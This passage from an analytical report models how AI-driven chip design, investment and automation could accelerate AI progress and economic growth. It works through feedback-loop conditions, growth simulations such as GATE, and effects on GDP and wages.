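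Google's evidence comes mostly from its own chips, which outsiders cannot examine, while Cheng and colleagues used public designs that may differ from Google's. Both could be right about the chips they studied. The evidence from the public designs is more open, and it favours the critics. Neither side measured φ_Q, which depends on how much faster chips improve when AI gets better, but one of the critics' results is relevant to it. AlphaChip optimises a quick approximate score, and in their tests this score had rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.40 with properties of the finished design, such as power consumption and speed. An AI system could therefore get much better at optimising such a score while contributing little to better chips.

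Recent systems do far more of the design than placing blocks. Roach reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) that OpenAI halved the usual development time for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with the help of AI. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), the design was ready for the factory after about nine months, and AI is cutting the industry's usual cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

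A start-up called Architect Labs has gone further. ifeng's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports that two people wrote the specification for an AI chip named Redwood, and the company's AI system designed and checked the whole chip in under two weeks. An AI model running on Redwood also found ways to improve it. But so far the design runs only on an FPGA, a general-purpose chip that engineers can rewire to imitate another. The company projects that Redwood will do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a comparable Nvidia product once it is manufactured, which no factory has done yet.

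These cases show that AI speeds up chip design, which does not necessarily make chips better. A company that finishes its designs in half the time can release twice as many generations, but each may then improve less on the last.

### From designing chips to making them

Redwood also illustrates why Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as separate loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. The same factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build more factories and run them.

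Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The last column, from the paper on the three loops, shows how many times each loop could multiply effective compute by ten before approaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration alone | Room for growth |
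|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing new chips, many months | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | About 80% | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy |

The figure for chip technology starts from an estimate that computing power per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. Forethought lowers this to three because only part of the input was human thought, raises it to six because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it to four because the easiest discoveries come first. Approaching physical limits would reduce it further. The increase from three to six is little more than a guess, but r would remain above 1 without it. Forethought gives odds of only 65% despite such a high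 central estimate, which suggests that it has little trust in the estimate.

For chip production, the argument is theoretical. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of about 1. Any improvement in the robots' technology then raises r further. Scarce raw materials could reduce r below 1, though Forethought notes that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

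Forethought says that one can add up the values of r when several loops operate together. This sounds like a rule of thumb, but for software and chip technology it follows exactly from the two-field model. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields. For a given budget, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A·Q, because better software and better chips both allow more of them. Each spillover then equals λ in the field that receives it. The larger workforce also offsets part of each field's own difficulty, so that β−λ takes the place of β. The condition becomes

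λ_A λ_Q > (β_A − λ_A)(β_Q − λ_Q),

as long as neither field explodes alone. Multiplying out the brackets and dividing by β_A β_Q gives

λ_A/β_A + λ_Q/β_Q > 1,

which is the sum of the two values of r. In these terms, the example with difficulties of 0.5 and 0.4 describes two fields with λ = 0.5 whose original difficulties were 1 and 0.9. Their values of r are 0.50 and 0.56, which add up to 1.06.

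Under this rule, Forethought's joint estimate of 75% from the earlier section looks low. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be 82.5%, and pairs that are strong enough only in combination, such as 0.50 and 0.56, would raise the odds further. Forethought explains that its estimate is lower because the loops are likely to fail together. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to be of little help in research, every loop is weaker than it looks.

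### How long a loop takes to go round

The eigenvalue determines whether growth explodes but not when. Suppose the example's exponents (0.5 and 0.4, with spillovers of 0.5) begin to apply when software efficiency is tripling each year and computing power per dollar is rising 1.3-fold a year, roughly the recent rates. The table shows how much software efficiency rises under three assumptions about chips.

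| Years | Chips stop improving | Chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year | Software and chips speed each other up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14-fold | 24-fold | 35-fold |
| 10 | 42-fold | 150-fold | 820-fold |
| 20 | 140-fold | 3,000-fold | 4 million-fold |

In the last column, chips start out improving much more slowly than software, so software growth slows for almost five years, to little more than half its original rate. Growth takes about 20 years to return to the original rate, but efficiency still becomes infinite after 36 or 37 years, so an early slowdown does not rule out an explosion.

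The date when efficiency becomes infinite is very sensitive to the difficulty of chip research. If β_Q is 0.2, the value Bloom and colleagues found for chip density, and nothing else changes, this happens after about 12 years. Software growth still slows for the first three years.

These equations also assume that each improvement takes effect at once. A chip must be designed, manufactured and installed before it can help design the next one. If design takes nine months, as it did for Jalapeño, manufacture and installation take perhaps another nine, and training a new model takes three, then one full cycle takes 21 months. A one-year forecast would end before the first cycle was complete.

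Under Burtsev's limit of (ln R)/τ on growth with delayed feedback, a software loop with a feedback strength R of only 1.2 and a delay τ of three months could double a gain in a little over 11 months. A chip production loop with a much higher R of 4 would still need 12 months, because its delay is two years.

Once a better chip design is in mass production, it spreads quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so at least 60% of it comes from chips less than a year old. The delays may also shrink. Forethought argues that AI will automate the quickest parts of each loop first, and that the resulting progress will shorten the rest. In chip technology, for example, factories can often start printing a new design without delay, but they can't use an advance in ASML's printing machines until the new machines are built and installed. Forethought expects the slowest work,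 such as basic materials science, to contribute only a small part of progress.

The speed argument for leaving out hardware feedback therefore holds for a forecast that covers months but not one that covers a decade. In the example, projecting the recent trend in chips gives less than a fifth of the growth that feedback produces by the tenth year.

Research in other fields may shorten this horizon. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years, partly because of spillovers between fields and partly because higher output pays for more research.

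## Leaving out output, revenue and investment

In the six-year simulation, higher output pays for more research. This is an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises output and higher output funds more AI. Such a loop can make an economy grow very fast even if AI never improves.

### Workers that output can buy

A country that saves more can build more machines, but it cannot buy more people. Its machines eventually run short of workers, which is why growth in income per head stops in Solow's model. *Explosive growth from AI automation* removes this obstacle by supposing that an AI system can do a person's job for a fixed cost of c dollars per worker. Output is

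Y = B L^0.7 K^0.3,

where L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is the stock of other capital, and the level of technology, B, never changes. People save a share s of output and divide it between AI workers and machines. Investment can now increase both inputs, and doubling both doubles output, so the return on investment never falls. If savers divide the money in the way that maximises growth, output grows at a constant rate proportional to s/c^0.7.

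With American figures for labour and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if c, the cost of enough hardware to match a human brain, is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu call any growth above 30% a year explosive, so here the word means very fast exponential growth, not a singularity. Their central estimate of c at 2023 prices is about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20%, which Western countries have often reached, would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, the same saving rate gives growth of only about 6% a year.

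The result still holds with some complications added. If chips and machines wear out at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Investment delays of a few years lower the growth rate only slightly. But the calculation omits the cost of robots for physical work. It also holds the price of computing constant while the economy buys millions of AI workers.

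Any progress in AI lowers c. A tenfold gain in software efficiency would make this economy grow five times as fast, so repeated gains would make growth accelerate. Research on other technologies can also make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth becomes singular if r for the whole economy, about 0.32, is greater than the share of output that depends on inputs nobody can accumulate, such as land. This is the same as Kremer's condition, except that the workforce grows by adding AI workers instead of by people having children.

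### A condition with four terms

Davidson and colleagues combine this kind of investment with a network of research fields, and let AI do only part of the work in each. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Each f is the share of labour that AI supplies in one activity. The subscript Y stands for producing goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research, and A for research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Each β is a field's difficulty parameter. With λ set to 1, the field's r is 1/β. α is capital's share of output.

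The condition follows from adding up growth rates. The size of the AI workforce is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and the amount of money invested in chips. Suppose this workforce grows at rate x while the number of people stays constant. Research effort in software then grows at f_S·x, and on a balanced growth path software efficiency grows at f_S·x/β_S. Likewise, computing power per dollar grows at f_H·x/β_H. Investment in chips grows as fast as output. AI workers in production add f_Y·x to output growth, and better technology adds f_A·x/((1−α)β_A), where dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy accumulates. These rates sum to x times the left-hand side of the condition. If that side is greater than 1, a workforce growing at rate x produces workforce growth faster than x, so growth accelerates.

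The table uses β values of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research, and takes α to be 0.4.

| Activity | β | Only software research automated | 5% automation elsewhere as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | none | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Fully automating software research puts the economy exactly on the threshold, where growth is exponential at a constant rate. Only factors outside software push it past that threshold. In the simulation, the combination in the last column reaches a singularity within six years, but a closed model with the same software parameter would never reach one.

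Software research does not have to be fully automated. If AI did the same share of the work in all four activities, 13% would be enough. The threshold would be 17% if AI worked only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it worked only in hardware research.

These thresholds are low because β for hardware is only 0.2. Each percentage point of automation in chip research therefore adds 0.05 to the sum, five times as much as a point in software research. With 5% automation elsewhere, fully automated software research needs an r of 0.67 instead of 1. If ideas in chip research became harder to find as quickly as in software, β for hardware would be 1 and the required r would be 0.87. The 0.2 estimate is based on past progress in chip density, and AI computing may follow a different pattern.

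The thresholds also seem too low for the historical record, since computers have done part of chip design for decades without explosive growth. One explanation is bottlenecks. The formula treats f as constant, which is right only if the elasticity of substitution between AI's tasks and people's tasks is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI supplies 5% of the effective labour in a sector, that share falls to about 0.5% once AI labour in the sector has grown tenfold relative to human labour. The contributions from outside software then shrink towards zero. If the software term is exactly 1, growth speeds up for a while and then levels off at a higher constant rate, but if it is 0.8, the sum eventually drops below 1 and growth slows.

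Such bottlenecks prevent an explosion only if AI takes over new tasks too slowly, so forecasters need to know how quickly f is rising in each sector, as well as its level today.

### When output means one company's revenue

The money that pays for AI research mostly does not come from the economy as a whole, which is why it matters that output can also mean one company's revenue. Written out in full, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive has three channels:

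r·e₁·e₂ + y·(t + d) + y·e₂·(x + k)/β > 1.

The first term is the software loop. As before, e₁ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capabilities, and e₂ is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to software efficiency. The new symbols are also elasticities. A 1% rise in capabilities raises output by y%. Capabilities rise by t% for each 1% of extra training compute and by d% for each 1% of extra data. The rate of discovery rises by x% for each 1% of extra compute for experiments and by k% for each 1% of extra compute for running AI researchers.

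The middle channel needs no research. Better AI earns more, and the earnings pay for a larger training run, which produces better AI. In the last channel, earnings pay for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. Both channels disappear if y is zero, which could happen if AI got better only at the narrow set of tasks useful for improving algorithms.

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the economic channels have to contribute about 0.4. If only training compute counts, output has to rise by 6% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to provide that. Counting research compute as well lowers the required rise. Both e₂ and t are about 6.5, so if r is 1 and compute accounts for half of research effort, then (x + k)/β is 0.5 and the third channel adds 3.25y to the 6.5y from the second. Output then has to rise by about 4% per point, which means nearly doubling over the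 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

GDP has not grown nearly that fast, but the leading AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than that. If the condition is taken literally, such a company would be well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think loops within firms may drive an acceleration without a large effect on the wider economy.

However, revenue growth is a poor measure of y. Some of it comes from customers who are only now learning to use existing models. Some also comes from being ahead of competitors, and if every company's models improve by a point, the companies cannot all take revenue from one another. The firm-level reading also leaves out the effect on chip prices when all the leading developers buy more at once.

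Much of the money also arrives before the revenue. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology firms is forecast to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $755 billion in 2026. In the paper's model, spending between 2024 and 2027 implies that investors see a chance of a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Because companies can invest before the sales come in, the loop can run faster than the equation suggests, but it could also go into reverse while AI is still improving, if the improvement disappoints investors.

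### Whether a project should trade or improve itself

A company that wants better AI can put its systems to work on their own software, or hire them out and spend the earnings on chips. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works out the best division. An AI project's intelligence, I, depends on its software S and its hardware H:

I = S^u H^v.

Each unit of effort either adds a fixed amount to software or earns enough to buy a fixed amount of hardware. Intelligence therefore grows fastest if the project devotes a share u/(u+v) of its effort to software and the rest to earning money. If the exponents u and v are equal, the AI spends half its effort working for customers.

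The share of effort the project puts into buying chips does not depend on their price. If chips are cheap, the project gets more of them for the same share of effort. The share also stays the same if chip prices fall exponentially, or if the AI's work becomes steadily more valuable in a growing economy. This result is convenient but fragile, because it holds only if hardware and software have an elasticity of substitution of 1.

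Trading for hardware can turn slowing progress into an explosion. If u and v are both 0.6 and the project never buys hardware, the exponent in its growth equation is 0.6 and progress slows. If it divides its effort equally between hardware and software, the two grow together, the exponent is 1.2, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

Hoffman used the model to question a common argument that an AI project improving itself in secret would pull far ahead of everyone else. The argument holds only if self-improvement is both fast and faster than any other route to better AI. A project that gets ahead by trading still depends on the progress of its customers and suppliers, even if it keeps its algorithms secret.

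The model also covers borrowing, so it describes today's AI companies fairly well. A project that can borrow needs to do less work for customers. With equal exponents, once borrowed money supplies half of the project's resources, the AI works only on its own software and lenders pay for all the hardware. Such a project closely resembles the closed laboratory, since it sells nothing and only does research, but its stock of chips is growing and will stop growing if lenders stop lending.

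### Two models with the economy inside

Two large simulation models include production, investment and AI research together. Davidson (2023) presents the older one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* summarises it as a macroeconomic model of world output, software and hardware research, and AI training.

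Davidson guessed that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run as automating a fifth of them. Two feedback loops close this gap in the simulation. People invest more as AI becomes more valuable, and AI does more of the research on software and chips. In the median result, the gap closed in three years, which means effective compute grew about 21-fold a year. Effective training compute has since grown about tenfold a year, which would close the same gap in four years without any acceleration. The short forecast therefore depends more on the guess of 10,000 than on the feedback loops. At the recent pace, a millionfold gap would take six years to close.

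The newer model is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three parts. In the first, investment in chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, compute for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute for running trained models determines how many "digital workers" do them. In the third, digital workers, people and capital together produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, the same as Tadepalli's central value.

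*GATE* has an imaginary planner instead of companies. The planner decides how much the world should consume and invest so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. Epoch AI found that, even with modest returns to research, the planner can accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during that period is 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year.

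| Model | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 3 years (median) |
| *GATE* | The world in 2025 | Enough effective compute to automate most tasks | Less than two decades |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Singularity | Less than 6 years |

The times are not directly comparable, because the models start from different points and measure the time to different events. *GATE*'s two decades are also an upper figure based on cautious assumptions. Its much more aggressive default settings produce world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, call extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and warns that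 the software can fail to find the best investment path for some settings.

Growth is fast mainly because the planner invests so much. In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all that work, it would be worth paying a great deal to make that happen sooner. The $755 billion forecast for the five firms in 2026 is 3% of the planner's figure.

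Potlogea and Ho tried to close this gap by adding obstacles to investment. In one version, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. In another, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together, these changes reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. Potlogea and Ho say they do not fully understand the remaining difference. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but also accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

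The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of a gap this large. A planner can direct a quarter of the world's output into chips because nobody has to lend the money, bear the losses or get a building permit. Expanding faster costs more in *GATE*, but the model has no competing firms, prices, wages or interest rates. For the next few years, a simple projection of recent compute growth would probably predict investment better than a model that derives it from an ideal planner's choices. Adding the economy to a forecast can therefore make it worse if the added part describes what investors ought to do instead of what they do.

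*GATE* also leaves almost no room for the rapid AI improvement that closed models are used to study. Potlogea and Ho consider a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, impossible in the model, because software efficiency could rise by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000% a year. Closed models leave out output altogether, so neither they nor *GATE* can represent a laboratory whose AI improves a thousandfold before most businesses have changed how they work.

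The models also differ on what happens after full automation. *GATE* leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and notes that models driven only by accumulating inputs often predict that growth will plateau at that point. In Davidson and colleagues' model, research continues to improve every sector, so growth keeps accelerating.

 note that models driven only by accumulating more inputs often predict that growth will reach a plateau at that point. In Davidson and colleagues' model, research continues to improve every sector, so growth keeps accelerating.

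### Prices that rise with demand

An economic loop can also slow AI progress. Data centres compete with phones and personal computers for memory chips, and with households and factories for electricity. When AI companies spend more, they push up the prices of both, so part of the extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing.

The three-channel condition leaves this out, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that each kind of compute accumulates in proportion to output. If doubling the money spent bought only 1.5 times as much compute, each 1% of extra spending would buy about 0.58% more compute, and both economic channels would shrink to about 58% of their size. In the worked example, output would have to rise by 7% per point on the index instead of 4%. The software loop is unaffected as long as the company can keep running the chips it has.

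The effect of higher spending depends on how long suppliers have to respond. High prices encourage them to build more memory factories and power stations, but these take years. Higher spending may therefore do little except raise prices over a year or two, while most of it could turn into additional compute over a decade. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion cover short periods, when the economic loop is weakest.

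So far, prices do not seem to have slowed the overall expansion, since the world's stock of AI computing power is still growing 2.6-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold, which could mean the company is gaining a larger share of the world's chips, paying more for them, or both.

Local opposition works in a similar way. The data-centre cancellations of early 2026 were few compared with the industry's plans, but opposition is likely to grow as companies propose more sites and neighbours worry about their electricity bills. It would then slow the loop more as the loop speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could substantially slow AI deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

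*GATE* represents obstacles to expansion only through a cost that rises with the speed of expansion. The paper notes that this cost may not fully capture limits on electricity and chip-making capacity, and suggests that modelling these limits separately could substantially change when and how widely AI is used.

### Spending that outgrows the economy

Even if suppliers could keep up, someone has to fund the investment. Capital spending by the five firms in Wachter and Wachter's data has grown by about 49% a year since 2022. The spending forecast for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP, which grows by perhaps 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If both rates continued, the firms' spending would equal about 13% of GDP after five years and three quarters after ten.

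In October 2024, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) calculated that if AI investment kept growing at the same pace, it would matter for the whole economy within five years and become "totally unaffordable within a decade". It began to matter sooner than that. Less than a year later, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Deutsche Bank, AI spending was already keeping the United States out of recession, but could not continue to do so because it would have to keep rising just as steeply. The consultancy Bain estimated that revenue would fall $800 billion short of what was needed to pay for the computing power AI required.

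Spending has nevertheless continued to rise. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) says that exponential growth in inputs "quickly becomes impossible", but that investment showed no sign of slowing. The warnings were right about the arithmetic, which gives a date by which the trend must break but doesn't show how much sooner it will break.

By the same arithmetic, nearly nine tenths of the growth in the five firms' spending comes from a rising share of GDP, and the rest from growth in the economy. The economy-wide loop, in which better AI raises GDP and higher GDP pays for more chips, has therefore barely started. If that loop were driving the growth, spending could rise quickly while remaining a constant share of GDP. Investors are instead moving money into AI from other uses, which can make spending grow faster than GDP only until the share stops rising.

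If AI has not begun to raise output by then, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the compute that companies can buy would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

The slowdown in compute would delay an explosion but not prevent one if the software loop has r = 1.2, because that loop accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. With r = 0.8, software efficiency grows four times as fast as compute in the long run, so the slowdown would eventually cut the growth rate of software by about two thirds. Continued investment therefore matters most when a closed model already predicts that progress will fade.

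## What a capability forecast says about GDP, wages and interest rates

You need an equation that connects software to the economy to turn a forecast that software efficiency will rise 55-fold in five years into a forecast of GDP, wages or interest rates. The choice of equation largely determines the result. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, find that standard growth models allow anything from a lower growth rate, possibly below zero, to output that becomes infinite at a finite date.

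The simplest link treats software efficiency, A, as the level of technology in the whole economy:

Y = A · L^(1−α).

Here Y is output, L is the number of workers, α is capital's share of output, and the stock of capital is fixed at 1. If the number of workers is also constant, output is proportional to A, so it accelerates whenever software does and becomes infinite on the same day as software. This result only restates the assumption that 1% better software always brings 1% more output, so it is not a finding about the economy.

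That assumption doesn't match the record. Software efficiency has roughly tripled every year, while world output has grown by about 3% a year. A modeller can remove the mismatch by replacing A with A^x. Even if software caused all the growth in world output, x would be only about 0.03. But when A becomes infinite, so does A^x for any positive x, so output in the revised equation still becomes infinite on the same date. The small exponent only reduces how much output grows before then.

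### Tasks that AI does not do

The result changes if production needs many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) calls this a "weak link" production function because the tasks with the least output limit GDP. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses.

Let X be the output of the tasks that AI does and H the output of the tasks that people do, both equal to 1 at the start. The function that earlier combined AI labour with experiments now combines the two kinds of task:

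Y = [w X^ρ + (1−w) H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The weight w measures how important AI's tasks are, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the equation becomes

1/Y = w/X + (1−w)/H.

If AI makes X infinite, the first term disappears, leaving Y = 1/(1−w). Unlimited AI therefore raises output tenfold if AI's tasks have a weight of 0.9, but only twofold if they have a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in X, which raises output 1.8-fold. All further increases together add about another 10%.

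Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the same ceiling using s, the share of GDP that now goes to the tasks being automated. Unlimited automation of those tasks multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks with unlimited automation | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.03-fold | 1.06-fold |
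| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Half the economy | 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 37-fold | 1,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, and *GATE* uses about 0.61. The choice makes little difference to the ceiling for software alone but a very large difference for 90% of the economy, so anyone who quotes a ceiling should also give σ.

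The share is also easy to misread. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces 50% of economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a 19% rise if the share is a third of GDP and a 35% rise if it is half. The 50% therefore probably refers to half of what workers earn, since labour receives about two thirds of GDP.

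These ceilings also assume that nobody changes jobs. Suppose people originally did all the tasks, AI takes over 90% of them, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining 10%. Ten times as many people then work on each remaining task. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling rises from tenfold to 100-fold. If AI takes over half the tasks instead, the ceiling rises from twofold to fourfold. Reaching these higher ceilings requires displaced workers to be good at the remaining work, which may take years of training.

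Even without that adjustment, an economy could grow very fast before reaching a ceiling. If output rose tenfold to its ceiling in ten years, growth would average 26% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes this point in reply to sceptics who expect regulation, or a preference for human-made goods, to keep large parts of the economy free of AI. It adds that their arguments may require a lower σ than researchers often report for capital and labour.

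### When automation keeps going

All these ceilings assume the set of tasks left to people stays the same. Aghion and colleagues also study an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Output then grows at a steady rate for ever, even though the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. In their example, labour still ends up with about two thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and become expensive compared with everything else.

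As in Tadepalli's model of research, output is proportional to q^(−1/(1−σ)) when machines are plentiful, where q is the share of tasks left to people. If σ is 0.5, each 1% fall in q raises output by 2%.

Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from this process. By their estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving as fast as they did. These estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they describe as a "heroic measurement".

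The same reasoning gives a less arbitrary link between a closed model and GDP. Suppose each 1% rise in software efficiency reduces the share of tasks left to people by μ%, and companies have all the machines they need. Output is then proportional to A^(μ/(1−σ)), which is the earlier A^x with x determined by μ and σ. The table uses σ = 0.5 and applies several links to the background section's worked example, in which chips are fixed and efficiency initially triples each year.

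| Link from software to output | r = 1.2, after 5 years | r = 1.2, after 8 years | r = 0.8, after 5 years | r = 0.8, after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output proportional to A | 2,900-fold | 1.5 billion-fold | 55-fold | 270-fold |
| AI does a fixed half of the tasks | 2.00-fold | 2.00-fold | 1.96-fold | 1.99-fold |
| AI keeps taking over tasks, μ = 0.01 | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
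| AI keeps taking over tasks, μ = 0.1 | 4.9-fold | 68-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

With a fixed set of tasks, GDP statistics would barely differ between a software explosion and a slowdown. If automation continues and r is 1.2, output and software both become infinite after 9.1 years. But with μ at 0.01, output a year earlier is only 1.5 times its original level. Changing μ from 0.01 to 0.1 affects output after five years more than changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 does. No closed model contains μ, and it cannot be estimated from software efficiency data.

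Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation, output and research reinforce one another. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of private business, 3.6% a year, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5% a year relative to people, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

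The faster version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. In the slower version, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or can never do the last 3%, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which is true. Neither version includes a software intelligence explosion, which could make automation much faster than anything in the historical data. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

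### Narrow and broad capability

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. To represent this, Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into narrow capability, which is the ability to find better algorithms, and broad capability, which makes AI valuable in the rest of the economy. Software research needs only narrow capability, so the condition for software to accelerate does not depend on broad capability.

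Broad capability has a stricter condition. Let e be the percentage rise in broad capability when software efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability then grows e times as fast as software. If e falls as software improves, software can accelerate while broad capability slows down. Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in e for a 1% rise in A a superelasticity. Broad capability accelerates if

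p + superelasticity > 1,

where p is the exponent in the closed model's growth equation. If e is constant, the superelasticity is zero and the condition is the familiar p > 1.

In the worked example with r = 1.2, p is 1.1, so a superelasticity of −0.1 is enough to cancel the acceleration. At that value e declines very gradually, halving each time software efficiency rises 1,024-fold. Broad capability would then grow at a constant rate until software became infinite. If the software loop is stronger, e must decline faster to cancel the acceleration. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, p is 1.4, and e would have to halve with every 5.7-fold rise in efficiency.

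Cunningham and colleagues think a lack of data could cause e to fall. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger training runs might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. Other practical skills may depend on data that developers lack. Progress might then be fast wherever a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics and programming, and slow in work with vaguer goals. They think narrow capability is more likely than broad capability to accelerate in the near term.

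They also admit that the division is too simple. A system good only at optimisation might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with the skills that lack data. That would make e rise instead of fall.

Existing measurements do not settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues infer a superelasticity close to zero from the nearly straight-line relationship between the Epoch Capabilities Index and training compute. But benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, so the index may follow narrow capability more closely than broad capability. Even a good measure of broad capability would not be enough to determine GDP unless output rose in proportion to it. If the effect of capability on output also changed as AI improved, the condition would need another term.

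### Wages

Wages can fall while output rises. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies when this happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises along a path set outside the model. People can do all the tasks, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another.

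A small example shows how wages behave. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the economy has one unit of labour and K units of capital, which stands for machines of every kind. A unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour in any task that both can do. If machines can do a share φ of the tasks and people do the rest, then

1/Y = φ²/K + (1−φ)².

The wage is the extra output from a little more labour, which works out as Y²(1−φ)².

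| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, K = 4 | Wage, K = 4 | Output, K = 9 | Wage, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

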